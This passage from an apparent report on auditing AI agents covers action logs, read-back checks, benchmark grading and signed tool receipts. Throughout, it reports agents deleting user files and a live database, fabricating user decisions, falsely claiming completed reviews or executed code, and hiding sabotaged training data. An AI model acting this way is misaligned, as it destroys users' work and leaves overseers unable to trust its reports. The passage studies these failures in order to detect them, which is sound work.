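ACR and RF belong to a wider framework in which Nian and colleagues argue that an audit also needs the context of each action, enough information to test it against a policy, the chain of responsibility, and protection against tampering. None of the eleven earlier systems and proposals they rated covered all these points, and only two protected their records against undetected changes. They also report that many tools record some actions but omit the fields needed to reconstruct them, and that retries, approvals and handovers between agents rarely appear as identifiable steps.

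They also scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects with their own scanner and found 617 security problems. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. They treat these findings as indirect evidence of poor records, because a project without basic security is unlikely to have trustworthy logs. That may be true, but a project can check its inputs badly and still log every call. The 617 findings may also include many false positives. When they scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the scanner, automatic sorting classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false positives.

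Speed is not a good reason to leave fields out. The paper's Aegis software, which intercepts tool calls, records the full arguments and output of each one and adds a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But the paper does not calculate ACR or RF for any deployed agent, so its evidence does not show how complete agents' logs are in practice.

### The reference record

To calculate any of these rates, an investigator needs *E*, the full set of executed actions, which nobody can access directly after the run. The investigator has to use a reference record instead, such as a mail server's list of sent messages, and that record can also have gaps.

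Suppose the reference record in the example misses 4 of the 200 actions, and the log omits two of those four but records the other two correctly. The table shows how this changes the score.

| | All executed actions | Reference record |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 200 | 196 |
| Matched log entries | 190 | 188 |
| Omissions | 10 | 8 |
| Fabrications | 8 | 10 |
| Distortions | 5 | 5 |
| Total errors | 23 | 23 |
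| ACR | 0.950 | 0.959 |

The comparison now wrongly counts the two actions that only the log recorded as fabrications, and it misses the two actions that neither record contains, which are real errors. The total is still 23 only because these mistakes happen to cancel out.

A disagreement between two records does not show which one is wrong. Zhao and colleagues invent a case in which an agent's log lists three emails and the mail server's log lists four. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route that its log does not cover, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. Zhao and colleagues recommend calling such a case undecidable until another record shows who sent the email.

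Detecting an email missing from an agent's log requires a second record, such as the mail server's log. Zhao and colleagues prove this with two possible histories that leave the same agent log. In one, the agent sends two authorised emails and the log contains both. In the other, it also sends an unauthorised email that the log omits. No test that reads only the agent's log can distinguish the two histories. Most agents have no second record by default. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime.

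Whether a log has omissions also depends on the record it is compared with. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time in the version that Dai and colleagues tested. When the model sent several in one reply, the runtime rejected them all and prompted it to send one, and the log contained neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason or for a faulty argument left gaps in 19 of 28 runs. These gaps are omissions if the log is compared with everything the model sent, but not if it is compared with the executed commands, because the rejected calls never ran. An investigator would need the rejected calls to find out what the model tried to do, but not to find out what changed on the computer.

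Matching can introduce errors even when both records are good, especially if one is ordinary prose. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple rules to match the claims in agents' closing messages to logged actions, and a language model to match the rest. They checked 99 of the model's decisions by hand. The model had found support in the log for 67% of those claims, but the human coder found support for only 36%. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts on whether claims were true.

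Better matching cannot recover an action that is missing from both records. The table has two such actions, and they raise the ACR because they are counted neither as actions nor as omissions. A fault that hides the same actions from both recorders therefore makes the log look more complete than it is.

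## Reading back the effect of an action

In the change-of-address example, a second query plays the same role as the 514's punch brushes. After the runtime sends the update, a program fetches customer 59751's row from the database and stops the run if the address in it differs from "40 Harbour Road". This is a read-back, an observation of the result by a route other than the command that caused it. It takes one extra query and would have detected the runtime's crash.

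An agent that can write to a database or folder can usually read from it too, so a read-after-write check is rarely hard to add. In July 2025, a user of Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that runs commands and edits files on a computer, lost a folder of work because the agent didn't run this check.

### The Gemini CLI incident

The user was Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, who was trying the agent on some coding experiments. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the sequence:

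1. The agent replied, correctly, that it could not rename the folder it was in. It suggested making a new folder and moving the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that makes a folder. No folder appeared, but the agent carried on as if the command had worked.
3. It told Windows to move the files into the missing folder. By Gupta's explanation, Windows found no such folder and treated the name as a new filename. Each file in turn took that name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.
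4. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent looked for the files in a folder that had never existed, then told Gupta that it had lost the data.

WinBuzzer calls the lack of verification the core technical failure. It credits Gupta with observing that the agent never ran a "read-after-write" check, a term storage engineers use, on its `mkdir` command.

The third step is doubtful. In a post quoted by commenters in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, Gupta admits to "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and to using AI for the analysis. One commenter reports that Windows rejects such a command with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another points out that the overwriting should have left one file with the folder's name on the desktop, but the output shows none. The commenters did not agree on where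 the files went. Microsoft's page on the `move` command doesn't describe the renaming, although tldr's *move*, a short guide, does. According to the guide, `move` is another name for a different command in PowerShell, one of the Windows command lines. The AI Incident Database describes Gupta's transcript as a PowerShell conversation.

A read-back would have caught the failure under any of these explanations. Listing the contents of the desktop after `mkdir` would have shown that no new folder existed, before the agent had moved any files.

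### Success messages

Agents often rely on a command's exit code, a number the program returns when it finishes. Hitachi's *mv command (moves files or directories)*, a manual page for the Unix counterpart of `move`, gives the usual convention, in which 0 means normal termination and 1 or more means an error. The published accounts don't give the exit code `mkdir` returned to the agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes Gemini telling Gupta that the command "likely failed silently", but this was a guess made after the loss.

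An exit code is worth about as much as the 1442's echo check, which could pass a card with a missing hole. It is a little better in one respect, because a program normally returns an error if the operating system refuses the change. But the code reflects the program's own rules about what counts as success. Commenters in the frontpage thread tried moving files to a folder that didn't exist, with these results:

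| Command | What happened | What an agent would see |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, one file | The file got a new name | Exit code 0 |
| Linux, three files | Nothing moved | "No such file or directory" |
| Windows, one file, with a backslash after the folder's name | Nothing moved | "The system cannot find the path specified" |

The 0 in the first row is correct because `mv` should rename the file there, but a user who wanted the file in a folder still has no folder. With three files, the same mistake makes the command fail. In the Windows example, the backslash marks the destination as a folder, so a carefully written command can include part of the check.

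Some success messages are false. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes one in MedAgentBench, a test in which agents work with simulated patient records. When an agent submits a new entry, the software checks that the request is in a readable format and replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark changes the record. The MedAgentBench paper explains this simplification, but nothing the agent reads mentions it, and the benchmark's grader accepts the message as evidence of the write. Read requests do reach the records, so an agent that looked the patient up again would find its entry missing.

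In AgentDojo, another benchmark, the tool for reserving a rental car leaves the end time out of the stored booking but includes it in the success message. The message repeats the agent's request, so comparing the message with the request would never reveal that the booking lacks an end time.

### Scoring the final state

Many benchmarks grade the state an agent leaves behind rather than its account of what it did. Bellibatlu and colleagues list WebArena, AppWorld, OSWorld and AndroidWorld among them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how the grader in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, compares the final database with a target state. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the target comes from a reference sequence of correct tool calls. This is close to how the 514 compared a punched card with its source card. The benchmark's author can specify the target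 completely because they invent the task, but an ordinary customer's request never specifies the result that fully.

*STAGE-Claw* (2026) uses real file systems, calendars and email, and accepts any of a set of final states as long as the agent also preserves the relevant existing data. This suits office work, where a request can have several good outcomes.

Comparing two databases is not a fully independent check if the same tools produced both. In τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, one tool adds mobile data to a customer's line. Its description requires the line to be active, but the code that enforces this is disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues watched the tool add 40 GB to a suspended line, create an $80 bill and return a success message. In 1,120 runs they then constructed around the fault, the grader rewarded every top-up of a suspended line. When they repaired the tool, the grader failed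 the runs. None of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers the fault, so the experiment doesn't show that published scores are wrong. It does show that the comparison has the same weakness as the student's wiring diagram, because one mistake affects both sides.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a benchmark that tests for unwanted changes as well as the requested one. It has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each comes with a starting state, conditions that the final state must meet, and a list of the changes the user has authorised. A fixed program takes the agent's successful changes from the record of the run, replays them in order on the starting state and tests the conditions. It gives no weight to the agent's closing message and uses no language model as a judge. Then it looks for what the benchmark calls collateral damage:

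collateral damage = changes made \ changes authorised

For example, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. The agent replies but also adds a comment to the company's internal ticket about the outage. The reply meets the goal, and the comment is collateral damage.

Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, made 2,211 runs. They met the goal in 89.2% of them, but 12.8% of those successful runs also contained an unauthorised change. In 45 of the tasks, the request is deliberately ambiguous, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two. The agent should ask which one, so the benchmark counts any change as unauthorised and sets no goal that the agent could fail to meet. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised change. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal about equally often, at 88.1% and 87.6%,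 but made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of their runs.

SABENCH calculates the final state from the recorded calls rather than reading it from a live system, so other researchers can reproduce every score. But if a tool returned "success" without doing anything, the replay would include a change that never happened. Outside a simulation, someone has to check the live system itself, such as the mailbox.

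### Effects that nobody can undo

When the 1402 found a bad card, the operator threw it away and the computer punched another. But when an agent reads back an email it has sent and finds the wrong recipient, it is too late to stop the email. In SABENCH, 7.6% of all runs, or about half of those with collateral damage, had an unauthorised effect outside the user's workspace.

When an agent sends a message or a payment, the best evidence of what happened is often in the other party's records. The "sent" folder shows only that the sender's mail program accepted a message. The receiving server's log shows that the message arrived, and the recipient can produce the text. For a payment, the bank's record shows the amount and the account that received it, and the payee's books show whether the money matched a debt. An agent normally can't alter these records, so checking them gives better evidence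 than rereading the sender's own files.

The other party's records are slow to update, and that party may refuse to share them. A bank might not list a payment until hours after the agent sent it, so a missing entry is poor evidence of failure. An agent that responds by paying again may pay twice. A unique reference number helps if the bank rejects a second payment with the same number.

Since none of this brings the money back, part of the comparison has to come before the action. According to its documentation, Gemini CLI shows the user which lines a file edit will remove and add, then waits for approval. A program could likewise compare the payee and amount in a tool call with the invoice before the runtime sends the payment. That would catch a wrong amount, but the bank's record would still be needed to show that the payment went through. Researchers have also begun to test whether agents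 withhold irreversible actions when they should. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) cites one such test, AgentAbstain, which includes cases where the reason to withhold the action emerges partway through the task.

Deleted files can be recovered if a copy exists where the agent can't reach it. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude, after being asked to renumber pages, deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Dropbox had kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach. These could show what had been in the folder and were also used to restore it.

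The delay before the check also matters. Cross describes another case, from September 2026, in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to modify only a test copy. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the agent apologised afterwards. It deleted more than 460 files a second, so a check after one minute would have found about 28,000 gone. By contrast, when the 514 stops for an error, only one more card has reached the punches.

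### Reads that leave no trace

Reading a customer's row doesn't change it, so a read-back can't show who has looked at it, as with the forbidden lookup in CRMAgentBench. SABENCH's checker ignores reads, so an agent could open every message in the mailbox without losing a point.

An access log on the system that holds the data can substitute for a read-back, with an entry for each query the system answers. A file's "last accessed" time is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the latest access and many computers update it rarely. Even a complete access log shows only that the agent fetched the row containing the customer's details. An investigator would need records of outgoing messages and web requests to find out whether the agent then sent them elsewhere.

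### Other programs and cached copies

If another system restores the old address overnight, a read-back right after the update passes, but one the next morning fails. Version numbers can distinguish the agent's change from the later one. Suppose the agent's update creates version 7 of the row. If the next morning's query returns version 8, something has changed the row since, and a change history can show which account did it. The history can also show when a read-back passes even though the agent did nothing, because a clerk corrected the address by hand.

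Another program can also change a file after the agent decides to write to it but before the write happens. KumarADITHYA123 (2026) proposed a fix for one such case in Gemini CLI, where a file might change while the user is reviewing and editing the text that the agent wants to store. The fix cancels the write if the file has changed, so that the agent doesn't blindly overwrite the newer contents. The 1402's optional Punch Feed Read similarly allowed for holes already in the card.

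A different problem comes from caches, which are temporary copies that software keeps because they are quicker to reach than the originals. Suppose the shop's software puts the new address in a cache and tries to write it to the database a few seconds later, but fails. A query answered from the cache returns "40 Harbour Road", and the check passes. Larsen's tape recorder would have had the same fault if it had compared its register with itself instead of running the tape back.

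The check therefore has to bypass the cache or come from a machine that doesn't share it. A check made too far from where the data was written can raise a false alarm, because large databases often keep several copies and the query may reach one that hasn't received the update yet. A second query a little later should clear the alarm. For an address, the label on the next parcel is better evidence than either query, since it shows which address the warehouse used.

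### Extra actions behind a correct result

A query that fetches only the address will miss a change to the customer's phone number. A program can catch that change by comparing the whole row, or the whole database, before and after the run. The contracts that Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote for their audit include "frame clauses", which require everything outside a tool's advertised effect to stay the same. The 514 made a similar check on a column when it stopped at an 8 that it had never tried to punch. On a busy database, the comparison will also pick up other people's changes, so the program needs the change history to separate them from the agent's.

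Comparing states cannot recover the order of events or an email the agent sent along the way. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, that had perfect scores on τ²-bench. In 48 of them, the agent broke at least one procedural rule. Many of these breaches were probably minor, since in 449 of 723 instances recorded across a larger set of runs, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which usually harms nobody. But an agent that skipped a required confirmation could also get a perfect score.

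### When the agent checks its own work

Gemini CLI's documentation recommends rereading a file after an edit or, better, running the project's tests. An agent can easily do both by itself, and they would catch many ordinary mistakes. But Gemini might not have been able to check its work in Gupta's case. It told Gupta that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, and the new folder was supposed to be outside it. If that was true, the agent could send commands that affected the desktop but could not look at the desktop afterwards, while Gupta could easily see it.

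A model that checks its own work also skips the second reading of the source. If it has misread the customer's house number as 14, it will look for 14 in the row, find it and report success. A second model could check the row against the customer's original message without seeing the first model's tool call, which would be closer to the 514's separate comparing brushes. An ambiguous message might still mislead both models, as a badly written 1 could mislead both typists.

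The 514 also stopped automatically. An agent can skip the check, misinterpret the answer, or continue in spite of it, as a 1442 does with its check-stop switch off. If it then writes "I have confirmed the new address", that is only another self-report. If an ordinary program runs the query after every update and halts the agent on a mismatch, the model no longer decides whether to check or stop.

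The runtime may be the wrong place for such a program, even though it is the obvious one. Suppose an engineer has connected the runtime to the shop's test database by mistake. The runtime updates the customer's row there, reads back "40 Harbour Road" and passes the check, but a query from the warehouse's own computer would return "12 Mill Lane".

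## Logs and reports written by the model

Writing a self-report doesn't involve checking the result at all, not even in the wrong database. The model generates the report from its context, the text it has received and produced so far, which includes the customer's request, its own tool calls and whatever the runtime returned. If a returned result gives the new address, the model can copy it into an accurate report. But nothing forces the model to rely on that result rather than on the request or on how such reports usually sound.

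In the change-of-address example, a model that never made the call to change the address can still write "Customer 59751: address changed to 40 Harbour Road", because the customer's request contains every detail in that entry. A clerk could likewise list the holes in a new card by looking at the source card, even if the punch had cut none of them. Asking the model whether it is sure adds little, because it rereads the same text.

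### Entries that build on other entries

Each entry the model writes becomes part of the context for the next one. Agents on long tasks also keep notes in files so that a later session can continue the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that created four to-do files and reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when the folder held 10. The agent corrected the count in the project's status file only after the user asked about the jump. If the user hadn't asked, a later session could have started from 14, much as a missing hole in gangpunching is repeated in every card that follows.

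Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a worse case. An agent was supposed to ask a user about product decisions and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The question tool was broken, and the runtime returned an acknowledgement with no answer for all sixteen calls. After each one, the agent's reasoning named a choice the user had supposedly made. The agent saved these choices as the user's decisions and presented a summary, and the baffled user asked where the answers had come from. An agent reading only the decisions file would have had no reason to doubt it.

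A log will also have gaps if it depends on the model to write each entry. *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, a 2026 study, asked agents for progress reports at set points in a task. In one of its two settings, the agents often left out the report or made a tool call instead. Wrong values were a much smaller problem in that setting, but they were the main error in the other. Most of the models also sent another report after the task was over, when they should have sent none.

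### Error, invention and concealment

A false report may come from a misreading, have no basis at all, or be an attempt to hide something. An honest error can be traced to something in the record. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker but kept only one line of its output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean." It had misread the line, which showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error.

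The sixteen product decisions had no such source. Transluce's scoring rules count a claim like this as fabrication, even if the agent never admits in its reasoning that the claim is false, because there was nothing for the agent to be mistaken about. A reviewer can therefore tell error from invention by searching the record for anything the claim could have come from, without guessing the model's intentions.

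Concealment is harder to establish because an investigator has to show that the model had the accurate information and withheld it. The best evidence is conduct, such as deleting a log, repeating a claim after the user has corrected it, or admitting something only under direct questioning. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced data in a training pipeline with zeros and let the run appear successful. The model disclosed the change only when someone asked directly. Its accurate answer suggests that it had the information all along.

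Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and occasionally it shows an intent to deceive the user. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini to factor a seven-digit number. A summary of its reasoning showed it noticing that it had skipped steps and then deciding to tell the user that it hadn't. They chose the example because it was so blatant. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes such stated intentions as rare and finds self-serving falsehoods without them more common.

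Reasoning that contains no plan to deceive is weak evidence of honesty, because the model also writes the reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less "monitorable" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes this evidence harder to rely on.

Another test is to count errors in both directions. *MCAIR* (2026) scores each run 1 (yes) or 0 (no) on whether the agent completed the task, and again on whether its report claims completion. An agent can claim success on a task it didn't complete, or complete a task without reporting that it did. Random slips should produce some of each. If nearly all the errors are false claims of success, chance is a poor explanation, though that still wouldn't prove intent, since training can produce the same bias.

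### Two cases from 2025

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, falsely claimed to have run code. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that the graders used in training had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure.

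In the other case, in July 2025, Replit's agent, which writes and runs software, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze on changes. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent then said that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes documentation stating that a rollback covers "any database changes".

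Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin suspected the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The agent's tool calls before that answer would help show which. If it had tried a rollback and received an error, it was mistaken. If it had checked nothing, it made up the claim that every version was gone. If it had read the documentation shortly before answering, concealment would be the better explanation.

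The agent's confession attracted more attention than its mistake about the rollback. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying, when pressed, that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment". This was also a self-report, and the agent produced it after Lemkin's complaints were already in the conversation. People are more inclined to believe a confession than a boast, even though it can be just as poorly grounded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, but nothing comparable supports the agent's claim that it panicked.

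Masad announced separate test and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they would not correct a false statement about whether the damage can be undone.

### How often agents misreport their work

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent must review files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service. All the files fit within each model's context limit, and the agent can open all of them. The benchmark counts a file as read if a single line unique to it appears in a tool result, which is a very generous standard. Twelve models made 1,140 runs.

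The agent left at least one file unread in 774 reviews, or 67.9%. In 409 of those, it explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 213, it did not mention the gap, although the prompt had asked how it had scoped the review. It admitted the gap in only 152. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

In runs where the model falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% in runs where it opened every file. The program counted the files, but a language model classified the claims. The researchers had also adjusted the tasks until they brought out the behaviour, so the rates apply to long, tedious reviews rather than ordinary use.

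In a separate experiment with six models, requiring them to delegate parts of the work to other agents increased the number of complete reviews but didn't solve the problem. When a review was still incomplete, each model failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of its reports. A main agent that delegates has to report on work it knows about only from other agents' reports.

To study ordinary use, Yang and colleagues took 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared each report with the session record, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. They did not count a claim as false just because a test was missing.

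Transluce used a language model to judge 4,788 sessions from the same collection and found that agents oversold their work in 34.7%. The two figures are close but not fully independent, because they share a data source. Only 1.8% of the sessions were severe, meaning the overselling was blatant or had serious consequences. In 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rates were 5.7% for overselling and 0.1% for severe cases. The rates evidently depend heavily on the users and tasks.

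Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 false claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. Of these, 69% overstated success, and only 13, about 4%, misstated the history of the agent's actions. In a typical case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done." It had taken all of those steps but pushed to the wrong repository, so the request it was meant to update hadn't changed. A log check would miss this failure, but an effect check would catch it. Users probably notice broken software more readily than an invented command, so the true share of claims that misstate actions may be higher than 4%.

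Correcting a challenged claim took a median of three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of agent time. That is little work, but the user has to notice the problem first. One report said production was "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check of the previous version of the software, so a user who glanced at the check would have seen nothing wrong.

### Whether the rates have fallen

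Anthropic's own measurements suggest that Claude Fable 5 summarises its coding work much more honestly than Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the test, Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

The improvement does not extend to every kind of report. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of 100 runs. In 39 of the other 53, almost three-quarters, it falsely claimed a complete review. The GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI trained against o3's false claims, still claimed completeness in 48% of their incomplete reviews and misled the user in 94% of them. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to say things it knows to be false.

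Evidence from real sessions is harder to compare over time. Transluce's rates run from 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 down to 17% for Opus 4.7, but this drop may not reflect progress, because the figures rest on 37 and 46 sessions and people gave the models different tasks. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of agents' misbehaviour, but that share could have grown because other faults became rarer. None of these studies ran the same test on o3 and on current models, so a single rate of change from 2025 to now cannot be calculated from them.

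### Checking claims against signed receipts

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes checking the model's statements against records that the runtime makes. A receipt here is a signed record of one tool call. The method has six steps:

1. The user makes a request.
2. The runtime carries out the tool call and creates a receipt. This contains the tool's name, the time, digests of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as an email's sender. The runtime signs it with a secret key.
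3. The runtime gives the model the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key.
4. The model writes its answer. It labels each claim by its source, for example as a direct observation, an inference or a finding that nothing exists, and cites a receipt.
5. A separate program looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the stored count and facts.
6. The user receives the answer with a trust rating.

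If a model reports a change of address without making a call, it has no receipt to cite. If it sent "14 Harbour Road" but reports "40 Harbour Road", the receipt contradicts the report, provided the runtime extracts the address as one of the facts.

Basu states that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the formula in the paper covers only the identifier, the tool name, the two digests and the time. It omits the count and the extracted facts, which many of the checks depend on. The model can't edit receipts, so it can't exploit this. But someone with access to the stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5, and the signature would still be valid. An auditor would need the original output to detect the change.

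Basu tested the method on 1,800 prepared answers in four languages. A third were correct, and the rest each contained an inserted falsehood of one of six types, with 200 answers per type. The table compares the receipts with the simpler method of asking the model the same question twice and flagging any differences.

| Inserted falsehood | Caught with receipts | Caught by asking twice |
|---|---|---|
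| A tool call that never ran | 94.2% | 38% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% | 35% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% | 41% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% | 52% |
| An inference presented as an observation | 82.3% | 55% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% | 48% |

Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%. But the six types were equally common, so the rates in the table imply about 87%. Also, 5.8% of the invented calls got through, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Receipts still did far better than asking twice. They raised false alarms on 4% of correct answers, compared with 12% for asking twice, and added about 12 milliseconds instead of several seconds.

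The test may overstate how well the method works, because altering one detail in an otherwise correct answer produces a clear contradiction. The method also depends on correct labels. Models supplied the required labels in 85% to 92% of answers, and if a model labelled its guesses as observations, some of them could pass the check. Checking web sources takes longer, at 200 to 500 milliseconds, and can fail if a page has changed.

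A receipt records what the tool returned, which may be wrong. MedAgentBench's false success message would get a valid receipt, and so would an update to the shop's test database. A zero-knowledge proof, the alternative in Basu's title, can show that a particular model produced an answer without the user rerunning the model. The proof takes minutes to generate and doesn't solve this problem, because a model can run exactly as designed and still produce a false report.

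### Tying a claim to a passage

A report that cites a real document and comes with a real log can still mislead if the two don't belong together. The citation might come from another run, or from a later version of the document than the agent saw. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tying each claim to a passage of evidence and to the run that produced it.

Their software records the agent's actions in order, up to and including its answer, and computes a digest of the whole sequence. For each claim, it notes the exact position in the answer, down to the characters where the claim starts and ends. It does the same for the supporting passage and also stores the passage's text and the document's version. It then combines everything into one digest:

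*D* = SHA-256(run ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ evidence ‖ source versions)

SHA-256 is a standard function for computing digests, and ‖ means joining items end to end. To check a receipt, a program extracts the claim and the passage again from the stored files and recomputes *D*. If anyone has swapped in a claim, passage or run from elsewhere, the result will differ. A separate test then checks whether the passage supports the claim.

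The researchers tried 1,280 such swaps, and the check caught 1,275. It rejected only 0.3% of valid receipts. It caught 99% of swapped claims, whereas ordinary citations with a separate log caught 18%. Adding a shared run number to the citation and the log raised the 18% to only 23%.

The check on meaning was much weaker. In its simplest form, it accepts a claim if at least half of the claim's words appear in the passage. The passage "the database was not updated" contains every word of the claim "the database was updated", so the claim passes. In another test, the researchers altered valid receipts in ten ways. The software rejected all 144 receipts with structural changes but accepted all 16 with misleading but overlapping wording.

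A stricter version also looks for contradictions and requires every number and name in the claim to appear in the passage. On 384 claims judged by human annotators, it accepted 7% of the unsupported ones, compared with 32% for word overlap. It wrongly accepted 9% when tested on kinds of misleading wording held out during its development.

Creating a receipt, checking it and checking the saved copy again take about two milliseconds in total. Repeating the agent's run to see whether it produces the same record takes about 17 seconds. A valid receipt is not evidence that the answer is right. In a test of the mechanism, the software answered 128 questions by copying the title of the top search result. Every receipt passed, although only 7.8% of the answers matched the correct ones.

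Both methods depend on an honest and accurate runtime. Hu and colleagues state this assumption and note that their digest protects the record after the agent answers but cannot correct an event that the runtime recorded wrongly.

### Claims that receipts cannot settle

Every receipt would be valid for many of the false claims in Yang and colleagues' study. An agent that reports "All changes are in place" may have made each edit it lists but missed another form that needed the same change. To find that error, a person or another model has to read the request, the record and the code together.

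Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this with GPT-6 Astra. They gave it their categories of false claim and the record of the session up to the report. On 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the false ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. With only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers disagreed with some of the detector's alarms. For example, when an agent reported that an installation had created a file, the detector flagged the claim because the agent had not gone back to look for the file.

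All these methods start from claims, so they can miss what a report leaves out. On OverclaimBench, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of 100 runs, fewer than any other model, but in 54 runs it left files unread without saying so. A program that checked only explicit claims would have ranked it as the most honest of the twelve models. To catch omissions from a report, as with omissions from a log, a checker also has to start from the reference record, here the unopened files and failed commands, and check whether the report mentions them. If developers train models to avoid only claims that a checker can refute, the models may learn to write vaguer reports.

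### Why keep self-reports

An outside recorder captures actions but not the reasons for them. The shop's access log might show that the agent opened another customer's file. The model might write in its own entry that the customer had typed an order number belonging to someone else. An investigator can check that explanation against the customer's message, and might not know which message to look at without the entry.

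A reason is more useful if the model writes it before acting. The runtime could require a short statement of purpose in every tool call and store it before running the call. The statement might still be false, but the model could not have adjusted it to suit the result.

Self-reports can also reveal failures that nobody was looking for. In the 152 OverclaimBench runs where the agent admitted that its review was incomplete, it missed 77% of the planted defects, a larger share than in the runs with false claims. But readers of those admissions knew that the remaining files still needed review. A list of opened files shows this only to a reader who also knows which files the agent should have opened.

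A mismatch between a self-report and the reference record is evidence that one of them is wrong. If the agent reports sending an email that the runtime's record lacks, the mail server's log can show whether the report is false or the runtime's record has a gap. In the o3 case, the model claimed to have run code. A record of its tool calls would have contained no code execution, but neither would the record of an honest model that ran no code, so the problem was detectable only because of the model's claim.

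## Recording actions outside the model

For an agent, the equivalent of the 514's comparing brushes is a recorder that captures the actions themselves and stores its entries where neither the model nor the runtime can change them. Engineers can then check a log or self-report against those entries. They have to decide where to put the recorder, since an action passes through several pieces of software between the model and the shop's database.

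### Four recording points

| Recording point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The runtime | Every tool call it handles, with full arguments and results, including calls it refuses | What a command does after it starts; the runtime's own mistakes | Whoever controls the runtime, and the agent if it can write to the log's folder |
| A proxy between the agent and its tools | Every request and reply that passes through | Actions that take another route; what the tool did before it replied | Whoever administers the proxy |
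| The operating system | Programs started, files opened or changed, network connections | Why the agent acted; what happened on other computers | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| The service acted upon | Requests that arrived and the changes they made | Actions on other services or on the agent's own computer; who was using a shared account | Whoever runs the service |

Engineers usually record actions in the runtime because it already has the arguments and results. But an investigator also needs to catch the runtime's mistakes. In the address example, the runtime crashed after logging the update but before sending it. A second log written by the same code would probably contain the same false entry.

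A proxy is a program that passes messages between two others. A proxy between the runtime and the database would have received no update to record, so comparing its entries with the runtime's log would expose the error. It could also detect a slow update that succeeds after the runtime has logged a failure, provided it keeps waiting for the database's reply.

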